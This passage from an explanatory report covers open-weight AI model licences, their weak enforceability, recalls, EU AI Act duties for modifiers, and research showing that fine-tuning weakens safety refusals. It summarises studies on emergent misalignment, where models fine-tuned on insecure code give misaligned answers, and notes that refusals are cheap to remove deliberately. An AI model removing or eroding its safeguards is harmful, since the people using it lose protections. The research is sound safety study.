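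McDuff and colleagues also studied which restrictions developers choose for their own licences. They offered a free online tool that produced a licence with 10 mandatory clauses and let users add up to 15 more. Between March 2024 and May 2025, people used it to create 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. More than half covered models, and nearly half restricted the use of source code.

The most popular optional clause, a ban on intentionally deceiving people, appeared in only 25% of the licences. A ban on activities such as inciting violence appeared in 13%, perhaps because developers thought their models were unlikely to be used that way. The mandatory clauses already covered warfare, impersonation and some medical uses, so many people may have seen no need to add more. The researchers who built the tool support this kind of licence, and the people who sought out the tool probably did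 too. The 308 licences are therefore better evidence of what supporters want than of what most developers do.

Few of these developers could find out whether users obeyed their licences. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". Software can search public code for a model's name, but it may not be able to tell whether the use is allowed, because a program that writes fake reviews may look much like one that writes real product descriptions. McDuff and colleagues suggest marking models or their outputs so that people can trace them, and giving the public a place to report violations. Neither measure would help much with a private copy whose outputs never leave the owner's computer.

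### Whether there is anything to license

Even a provider that finds a violation may have trouble in court. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that providers may not own the things they claim to license. Their argument concerns US law, which matters well beyond the United States because both the Llama 4 licence and the Gemma terms choose California's law and courts. It goes roughly as follows:

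1. Copyright protects works by human authors. A model's answers come from a machine, so the provider probably can't own them.
2. The weights have a similar problem. An automated training process sets them, and a court could treat them as a purely functional procedure, which copyright does not protect.
3. A copyright licence gives someone permission to do what the owner could otherwise forbid. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people do not need permission to copy them, and breaking the licence does not infringe copyright.
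4. The provider must therefore find some other legal basis for its restrictions, and the most obvious one is contract law.

Henderson and Lemley compare this to a dictionary publisher trying to restrict how readers use the words they learned from its dictionary, even though the publisher never owned those words.

The second step is the least certain. Chae and colleagues note that there is no settled precedent on weights. A provider could argue that its staff made creative choices when they selected the data and designed the training. A court that accepted this argument might give providers much stronger rights over copies and derivatives.

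### The limits of contract law

A contract can restrict what someone does with material that copyright does not protect, but only if that person agreed to it. Meta has a reasonable case against a developer who clicked "I Accept" before downloading Llama 4. Meta also wrote its licence to bind anyone who uses the model, and Google wrote its Gemma terms to apply "regardless of the source" of the copy. Both companies have a weaker case against someone who got a copy from a friend or from a website that had removed the terms.

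US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website only links to, unless the user knew about them or should have noticed them. Chae and colleagues cite *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble*, a 2014 case in which a federal appeals court refused to hold an online customer to such terms. 95.8% of models lack the required licence text, so many users can plausibly say they never saw it.

Even a clear agreement might not make a licence's terms enforceable. Federal copyright law can override a state-law contract claim that would recreate copyright in something federal law leaves free for everyone to use. Courts disagree about when this happens, so the result may depend on where the case is heard. Henderson and Lemley think terms against competition would be less likely to survive this challenge than terms against harmful use. If they are right, Meta might have more trouble defending its 700-million-user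 limit than its ban on fake reviews.

They also considered laws against hacking and against bypassing digital locks, but found that these offer limited help. When a provider has released a model for anyone to download, it is hard to argue that a user gained access to it illegally.

Providers might also struggle to get a useful remedy. Courts usually base damages for a broken contract on what the injured party lost, and Meta may have lost nothing when a spammer used a free model. An order to stop would be more useful, but Meta would first have to identify the spammer.

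Duan and colleagues argue that developers cannot simply ignore licences. They warn that one violation can spread to many later models and become very difficult to correct, because nobody knows exactly which models depend on which. A developer that assumes weights are not protected by copyright could have to rebuild its product if a court later ruled otherwise.

A large company with its own lawyers is unlikely to take that chance to avoid asking Meta for permission. The terms therefore probably work best against the companies that are easiest to find and have the most to lose. They do much less to stop an anonymous person who already plans to break other laws.

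### The record of enforcement

In a 2025 article, Henderson and Lemley found no provider that had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its model terms. Providers had only suspended some accounts, as OpenAI later did with FoloToy. Suspending an account does not stop someone who already has the weights from using the model. McDuff and colleagues also noted in 2025 that courts had not tested behavioural-use clauses.

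There may have been a lawsuit since 2025, but Chae and colleagues still doubted in 2026 that usage policies were enforceable. One public dispute that year ended without a court ruling. Cursor had built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose licence requires large commercial users to credit it. Critics asked whether Cursor had done so. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* reports that Moonshot then called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership". The two companies seem to have settled the matter between themselves. Cursor had accessed the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, which made it harder for outsiders to tell whose terms applied.

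Authorities can act against harmful uses of a model without relying on its licence. In August 2024 a public prosecutor in California sued the operators of websites that made fake intimate images of real people. The complaint, which Henderson and Lemley cite, described how people had modified open-source image generators for this purpose. The prosecutor relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so it didn't matter whether the operators had agreed to a model's terms.

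Henderson and Lemley want legislators to decide which uses of AI are illegal, because private terms can discourage honest research and protect providers from competition. They accept that this would leave providers with even fewer ways to stop misuse. A law can apply to everyone who uses a model, including people who never saw its licence, although the authorities still have to find those who break it.

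Governments have sometimes relied on private licence terms. When a US agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta pointed to the Llama 2 usage policy, which prohibited certain high-risk uses. The agency later listed government review of model licences as one policy option. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain terms to accompany models. If Henderson and Lemley are right, such measures could give the public a false sense of security.

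### Recalling a published model

In November 2025 Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models and building with them, but people who had already downloaded Gemma could keep running it. Once other people have copies of a model, a provider acting alone can only close off ways of accessing it that the provider controls.

Meta has also stopped offering some of its older models. According to its FAQ, Llama 3.1 70B is no longer available through the normal download process, and Meta recommends Llama 3.3 70B instead. A developer who already has the old version can keep using it.

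The Llama 4 licence lets Meta terminate a user's rights only if that user has broken its terms. If Meta found a dangerous fault in the model and wanted everyone to stop using it, the fault would not give it grounds to demand that users who had kept to the terms delete their copies. Meta could still remove the download, ask Hugging Face to do the same, and ask the cloud companies that host Llama, including AWS, Microsoft and Google, to withdraw it. The cloud companies might well cooperate, as AWS did when Anthropic suspended Fable 5, and many ordinary users would then lose access quickly.

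OpenAI would be in an even weaker position with gpt-oss, because Apache 2.0 makes the permission to copy irrevocable. It could stop distributing the models and publish a warning, but others could legally keep sharing them. If FoloToy used gpt-oss in its teddy bear after OpenAI suspended its account, as Landymore suggested it might have, the suspension would not have affected the model in the toy.

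### The case for having a copy

The features that prevent a recall also protect users from the provider. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model cannot lose it the way Windsurf lost direct access to Claude or customers lost Fable 5 in June 2026. It can also keep using a version it has tested thoroughly.

The user can also keep its data private. Muse Glimmer is small enough that Meta could test a compressed version of about 17 gigabytes on a MacBook. A law firm could use it to search confidential documents without sending them to anyone. With a hosted model, the firm would have to trust the host's promises about storage and human review.

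Researchers also benefit, because they can run the same test on a fixed copy years later without worrying that the host has changed a filter or will suspend their account for asking about a forbidden subject. They can also study the weights directly, which no API allows. However, most providers of open-weight models do not publish the training data, so a researcher who finds a strange behaviour may be unable to trace it to the examples that caused it.

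Users can also repair a model without waiting for its provider. The hardware shop whose assistant refuses to discuss drain cleaner could fine-tune an open-weight model on sensible answers to such questions. Hugging Face found that one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough to fine-tune Muse Glimmer by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. The shop could rent a chip like this, but it would need someone who knew how to prepare the examples and test the result.

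The shop would also become responsible for everything a host normally does. If someone discovered a new way around the model's safeguards, the shop would have to find out and fix the problem itself, because no host would install a filter on its server overnight. Its own fine-tuning might already have weakened some of the model's other refusals.

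## What fine-tuning does to safety training

When the hardware shop fine-tunes a model on its own answers to customers' questions, the training usually makes those answers more likely by minimising

$$L=-\sum_i \ln p(a_i\mid u_i)$$

Here *u* is a customer's question, *a* is the shop's answer, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The sum does not include the model's refusals to help with fraud or weapons. If a change to the weights improves the answers about drain cleaner but weakens those refusals, nothing in the training corrects the weakening.

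### The 2023 experiment

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own computers. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to answer questions about images. Each run made one pass through its dataset.

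The researchers then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5, the worst score.

| Model | Dataset | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
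| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to about 105 of the 330 requests, up from 18. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than others. Changing the weights in larger steps generally made the model less safe, so a careless developer could get a worse result than the table shows.

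Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helped only partly. With 250 of them added to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000, it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model into a chatbot for high-school students. The company might trust the original model's safety record and test only whether the new one teaches well. It would then not discover that the chatbot had stopped refusing some harmful requests until students were using it.

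### Why refusals are fragile

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations researchers have proposed for why fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Safety training seems to affect mainly the first few words of an answer and a small share of the weights. A model that has learned to start with an apology will usually go on to refuse, but if thousands of new examples teach it to start helping immediately, it may carry on helping. Models also seem to slide back towards what they learned in their original training, which used far more text than the safety training.

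In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether the process of fine-tuning or the content of the examples weakens a model's safety. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. It stayed much safer than when they trained it on the datasets' original answers. The loss of safety therefore seems to come mostly from what is new to the model in the examples, whether content or format. Format may matter a lot, since earlier work they cite found that harmless examples with lists or mathematical notation tended to weaken safety most.

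This makes the problem hard for a developer to avoid, because it fine-tunes a model precisely to teach it something new.

### Results on newer models

In their main experiment, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly. They repeated every run five times with different random starting points and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests. For every combination of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models complied with substantially more of these requests than the original model did.

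The size of the increase depended partly on chance. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, two versions of Llama that differed only in their random starting point complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. The automatic judge also counted some harmless answers as compliance, such as a remark about the economy that one fine-tuned model gave when asked for insults to use on a relative.

In a follow-up, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues chose tasks with checkable answers and kept the version of each model that did best at its task, as a developer probably would. They then tested each of these versions on 1,840 unsafe requests. The table shows the percentage of responses that Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe text, classified as harmful.

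| Model | Before | School maths | Advanced science | Science quiz with one-letter answers | True-or-false questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The two highest figures, 48.7 and 35.8, are probably misleading. Fine-tuning had trained the Qwen models to give one-letter answers, so they answered the safety questions that way too, and Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless letters as unsafe. Of the other 14 results, five were better than the original model's and nine were worse, seven of them by less than two percentage points.

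These changes are much smaller than those of 2023, and Qwen3 4B usually became safer. But the choice of test can reverse the conclusion. After the maths training, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one set of requests and less safe on another. The 2026 study counted harmful answers, while Fraser and colleagues counted compliance, and a model can comply without saying anything dangerous.

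A developer therefore can't assume that harmless fine-tuning will either ruin a model's safety or preserve it. The provider ran its safety tests on the original model, not the fine-tuned one the developer is using. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found similar damage to safety in models that process sound.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with security holes, and it then gave disturbing answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Betley's model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 that the team had fixed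 in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course.

One explanation, suggested by the course material, is that a model may treat its examples as evidence about who wrote them. Insecure code in a course suggests a teacher, while the same code secretly endangering its users suggests a malicious or careless author. The model then starts to answer other questions as that author might.

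*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this idea on Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity, already present before fine-tuning, that seemed to represent such a character. When they suppressed it throughout training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model with no bad training, the share rose to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that the pattern causes the behaviour in that model, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still considers the general explanation an open question.

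The effect also appears in larger models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%. Such figures need some caution because the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and it may count a general loss of ability as misalignment (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect varied from question to question.

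Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals because the model may give bad answers to people who asked for nothing harmful. A bank that fine-tuned a model on old records of poor investment advice might expect poor investment advice from it, but would have less reason to check what it said about a customer's marriage.

### Checks when the host does the training

A host that fine-tunes a model for a developer can screen the training examples, test the new model before anyone uses it, and keep runtime safeguards in place afterwards.

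Microsoft documents the first two checks for its Azure service. An automatic system scans the training data before training. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and the developer is not charged and gets a list of the categories involved, such as violence or self-harm. After training, Azure tests the model for harmful responses before making it available.

Data screening alone cannot solve the problem that Qi and colleagues found, because Alpaca and Dolly contain nothing harmful to detect. Screening was also unreliable on openly harmful data in 2023. The researchers' GPT-4 judge flagged all 100 harmful examples they tried, but OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of the instructions. The test after training is more useful because it measures how the model behaves, regardless of what caused the behavior.

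OpenAI's checks may have improved since then. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's platform with the same harmless datasets that had made Llama and Mistral less safe, and on average it complied with fewer unsafe requests than before fine-tuning. The platform logged a test of about 13 minutes against OpenAI's usage policies before OpenAI enabled the model. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added other protections during training or while the model ran, but they could not see which. However, the fine-tuned model sometimes produced threats and crude insults that the original had not.

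Partway through the experiment, OpenAI emailed the researchers to warn them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the test questions asked for political persuasion. The researchers couldn't resolve the matter before their deadline and dropped the ten questions.

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. If it suspects abuse while a model is in use, OpenAI may hold back an answer until it completes further checks, stop the request, or block the individual user. These measures work even if fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals.

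The host can also change its standards without consulting the developer. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini had failed OpenAI's tests, although a model trained earlier on the same data had passed. The developer's examples were plans for analysing data. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, so the test was probably at fault.

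A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argues that fine-tuning through an API brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. That was a fair description of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. The GPT-4o-mini result suggests that a host can keep the two sets of risks further apart if it tests the models and continues to filter their answers.

OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning, and its *Supervised fine-tuning* says the platform is closed to new users. Existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models, and customers will then have to start again with another model. They may move to another host or choose open-weight models, where nobody has to run any of these checks.

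### When the developer holds the weights

A developer that fine-tunes a model on its own computers can check the result using the requests from Fraser and colleagues' tests and Llama Guard, which are both public. It can also run Llama Guard as a filter. But the developer has to know to check, and Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning developers are unaware that they may be releasing a less safe model. People who have the weights can also deliberately remove a model's refusals, which researchers have found easy and cheap to do.

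Some methods are meant to protect a model's refusals during ordinary fine-tuning. One, SafeLoRA, compares the model's weights before and after its original safety training and treats the difference as the direction of safety. When fine-tuning moves the weights too far from that direction, SafeLoRA corrects the change.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA often helped. On school maths, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2%, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The safest version reduced harmful answers to 2.5%, but accuracy dropped from 68% to 50%. For Qwen3 8B on advanced science, SafeLoRA made both safety and accuracy worse. A developer would have to test its effect on both, and would lose nothing commercially by leaving it out.

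### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive deliberate attempts to remove them. Most have trained a finished model to resist change, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training of several hundred steps or fewer, each a single adjustment of the weights, can consistently undo these safeguards. A likely reason is that safety training usually hides a model's knowledge without deleting it, so a little more training brings it back.

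O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the model from acquiring the knowledge at all. They chose biology that could help someone make a weapon, and filtered it out of the text used for the original training:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". It kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of them.
2. In the stricter version, the program discarded all the rest. In the other version, a small AI model read the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those that seemed harmless.
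3. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what was left, and compared them with a model trained on everything.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of other abilities. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, using 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). This resistance was more than ten times better than that achieved by methods applied after training.

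A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or connects the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested additional defences against this, but none worked when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied it with documents. Their models were also small and not especially capable; a leading model might work out some of what the filter removed.

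Filtering training data also works against only some dangers. It can withhold the specialised knowledge a model needs to help with a biological weapon, but not the ordinary English it needs to write a threatening letter. Filtering has to happen before training starts, so a provider cannot apply it to a model it has already released. Legitimate users lose the specialised knowledge too, though a vaccine laboratory could supply its own documents.

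For an open-weight provider, this may still be the most valuable safeguard available, because every copy starts out without the knowledge.

### R1 1776

In early 2025, the search company Perplexity altered R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 refused many questions about Chinese politics or answered them with the government's position. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that this censorship came both from filters in DeepSeek's own app, which interrupted or replaced answers on sensitive subjects, and from the model itself, which had been trained to avoid those subjects. The downloaded weights included the trained behaviour but not the filters.

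*R1dacted* (2025) studied that trained behaviour using 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor. DeepSeek's earlier V3 model, run on Microsoft's cloud, also censored some answers, but much less often than R1.

To remove the behaviour, Perplexity had experts identify about 300 censored topics, then found 40,000 prompts that touched on them and fine-tuned R1 on suitable answers, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. It published the weights of the resulting model as R1 1776. eWeek describes one of Perplexity's examples, a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 had restated China's claim to Taiwan and avoided the financial question, while R1 1776 analysed the risks, including possible Chinese retaliation against American companies.

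Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the company tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples in several languages, and that its mathematics and reasoning were as good as R1's. Microsoft found an exception when it made its own version, MAI-DS-R1. In Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, R1 1776 did significantly worse than R1 on a set of maths problems in Chinese. Microsoft was promoting a competing model, but it also confirmed Perplexity's main claim. On 3,300 prompts about topics that R1 blocked, in 11 languages, both altered models answered 99.3%. (Microsoft's summary says "blocked", evidently by mistake.)

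Microsoft trained R1 to answer the political questions and, using 110,000 safety examples, to refuse more requests that Microsoft considered harmful. In Microsoft's own tests, the resulting model, MAI-DS-R1, produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776. Fine-tuning can therefore add safeguards that the first developer left out, if the new developer wants them.

Many people outside China will think Perplexity improved R1 by removing these refusals. DeepSeek had trained them into the model under Chinese state rules, but it could not keep them in other people's copies, just as Meta cannot keep Llama's refusals to help with fraud in copies of Llama. Nothing in the weights marks which restrictions were censorship and which were safety measures. Perplexity gave up the same control when it published R1 1776, and Hugging Face has since listed 11 fine-tuned versions of it.

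## Who is responsible after a model is modified

Perplexity changed R1's weights and published the result, R1 1776, under its own name. If R1 1776 had begun to help people commit fraud, DeepSeek and Perplexity could each have blamed the other's work on the model. The EU's AI Act gives some duties to the provider of a model and others to the company that builds a product with it. It also sets out when a company that changes someone else's model or product takes over the provider's duties.

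### What providers must tell developers

The provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, must supply documentation to companies that want to build on it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what this includes:

- the model's intended tasks and usage policy
- its architecture, size, and kinds of input and output
- the instructions and tools a developer needs to build it into a product
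- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how the provider selected it

The provider must offer this information without being asked and keep it up to date. A toy maker could learn from it that the provider did not intend the model for children. The list does not include the results of safety tests, which the provider must record for the authorities. A developer that wants to know whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals may therefore have to test the original model as well.

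The Act adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

Below that level, providers of open-weight models may be exempt from supplying documentation to developers. To qualify, a provider must use a free and open-source licence and publish information about the model's architecture and use. Apache 2.0 should meet the licence condition, but Llama 4's licence probably doesn't, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out limits based on the number of users. As a result of the exemption, some developers who run a model themselves, with no host to check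 it for them, also have the weakest right to information about it.

### The one-third test

According to the European Commission, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

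A common estimate of training compute is

$$C = 6ND$$

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes during training. Each weight takes part in roughly six operations per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it.

Take a model with 7 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (15\times10^{12}) = 6.3\times10^{23}$$

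The threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model, or 2.1 × 10²³ operations. A developer that fine-tunes all the weights on 1 billion tokens uses 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold. It would need more than 5 trillion tokens to become the provider. The size of the model cancels out of the comparison, so a developer that trains all the weights exceeds the threshold only if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original provider did.

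If a developer cannot find out or estimate how much computing power the original training took, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. In our example, the second figure is about a sixth of the true threshold, but the developer's fine-tuning would still use only about one eight-hundredth of that lower figure.

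A developer that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for its own changes. It must document them, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the developer must also notify the Commission and meet the safety duties for such models.

The test applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing power it uses. This could matter for fine-tuning through an API, where the host keeps the weights. The European Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. OpenAI might therefore remain responsible for a model it fine-tunes for a customer. That would be reasonable,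 since OpenAI already runs safety checks on such models.

A developer can also become the provider without changing the model. If the original company has clearly excluded all use of its model in the EU, a developer that brings a product containing it to the EU counts as the model's provider. Llama 4's licence probably does not exclude all EU use, because it lets a US company sell products built on the multimodal models in France.

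### The test since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

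The one-third test, published on 18 July 2025, still appears to be the Commission's position. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake.

The guidelines are not binding. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also call the one-third figure "indicative" and require an assessment of each case. If a developer used a little fine-tuning to remove the safeguards from a very capable model, the Commission could argue that the developer had significantly changed the systemic risk and so become the provider. The Commission's FAQ suggests this is unlikely, since it says that developers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed one third.

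The Commission may also get more time to impose fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year deadline for imposing a fine, up to a limit of 10 years. This could be important for open-weight models, because a fault may be discovered in somebody else's product years after the download.

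### Why the Commission chose computing power

The test misses nearly all the fine-tuning that researchers have found to weaken refusals. Fraser and colleagues weakened them by fine-tuning on 14,624 harmless examples. Even if each example had 1,000 tokens, training our 7-billion-weight model on them once would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than 1/300,000 of the threshold. Perplexity's fine-tuning of R1 on 40,000 prompts was almost certainly far below the threshold too.

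The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It chose the measure because companies can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. A developer can also estimate it before training starts. A safety test would come closer to measuring the danger, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the result can depend on the choice of questions.

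The Commission also seems to have been thinking of a different kind of change, in which a company trains a model on trillions of new tokens. This probably gives the model new abilities, which may interest customers, and the new data may interest copyright owners. The Commission adds that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider should allow for smaller changes, such as ordinary fine-tuning, in its risk assessment.

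That still leaves a gap for smaller models. Our example is well below 10²⁵ operations, so its provider normally has no duty to assess systemic risk, and a shop that fine-tunes it does not become a provider. If a lower threshold made the shop a provider, it would have to document its changes and adopt a copyright policy, but neither would restore a refusal that fine-tuning had removed. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so the shop might still be liable under other laws if someone were harmed.

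### When a new use shifts responsibility

The Act has separate rules for finished products, which it calls AI systems. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system that someone else made if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
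- It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider must then normally cooperate with the new provider and give it the information it needs. The original provider does not have to hand over documentation if it clearly stated in advance that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

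An employer that uses a general writing assistant to rank job applicants may have become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the assistant a high-risk purpose. The one-third test is irrelevant here because the employer has not changed any weights.

Responsibility also depends on how the maker described the assistant. According to Mondaq, draft guidance from May 2026 treats a product presented as broadly useful as intended for high-risk uses unless its maker excludes them. If the maker did not exclude recruitment, it may have been responsible for a high-risk system from the start. Makers therefore have a reason to prohibit such uses in their instructions, even if they cannot see what customers do.

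These duties will apply to recruitment tools and similar systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI safety components in products such as toys from 2 August 2028. The EU has also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a function that only assists the user and creates no health or safety risk if it fails does not automatically count. The maker of a talking bear might argue that its chatbot falls outside the definition, but a regulator could cite the bear's telling testers where to find knives as evidence of a safety risk.

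### Whether to regulate developers directly

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers whether EU and UK law should place more duties on companies that modify models. It covers developers who fine-tune a model or extend it in other ways, such as with additional software, but not those who use it unmodified.

The argument for directly regulating developers who modify a model is that they can undo what the law requires of providers. They can remove safeguards, deliberately or by accident, or make the model more capable in ways that also help criminals. A provider cannot predict every modification, and if the law applies only to providers, the regulator may be unable to act against the developer that caused the problem.

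However, a great many developers modify models, from individuals to large corporations around the world. Some may not know enough about the original model to find the risks they have created. Rules that a large company can easily follow may also discourage a small one from building anything.

| Option | What it might involve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate developers | Testing modified models for dangerous abilities and reporting incidents | Hard to apply to so many different developers |
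| Regulate providers | Adding safeguards and limiting modifications | Misses some risks and may block harmless changes |
| Add no new regulation | Voluntary guidance, or clarifying when developers must compensate people they harm | May not reduce the risks enough |

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both providers and developers, and expect that providers will need legal duties to reduce the risks from modification. They would regulate developers directly only where developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

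This order makes sense for hosted models, because a provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer can test it before anyone uses it. But even for hosted models, a duty to limit modifications would give providers another excuse to turn away the competitors that Ramzanali and Rajan want to protect.

Open-weight models are a harder case. A provider can take precautions before release, such as filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, but it cannot inspect what people later do with their copies. The case for regulating developers is therefore stronger, but enforcement is harder. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. No regulator could examine them all, and the count leaves out private copies. A regulator might do better to concentrate on developers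 who have many users or who advertise that they have removed a model's safeguards.

### How a weak rule can make products less safe

A minimum safety standard for developers could backfire if it is too low. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a model of one regulator, one provider and one developer, who act in the following order:

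1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the provider's model, the developer's product or both.
2. The provider and the developer agree how to share the revenue.
3. The provider decides how much safety to build into the model.
4. The developer decides how much to add. If either company drops out, neither earns anything.

Safer products earn more, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so twice as much safety costs four times as much. Suppose the companies share the revenue equally. If the provider's model has safety *a* and the finished product has safety *b*, then in the simplest case their profits are

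$$\text{provider} = \frac{b}{2}-a^2 \qquad \text{developer} = \frac{b}{2}-(b-a)^2$$

The table shows what each company would do to maximise its own profit.

| Minimum for provider | Minimum for developer | Safety of model | Safety of product | Provider's profit | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
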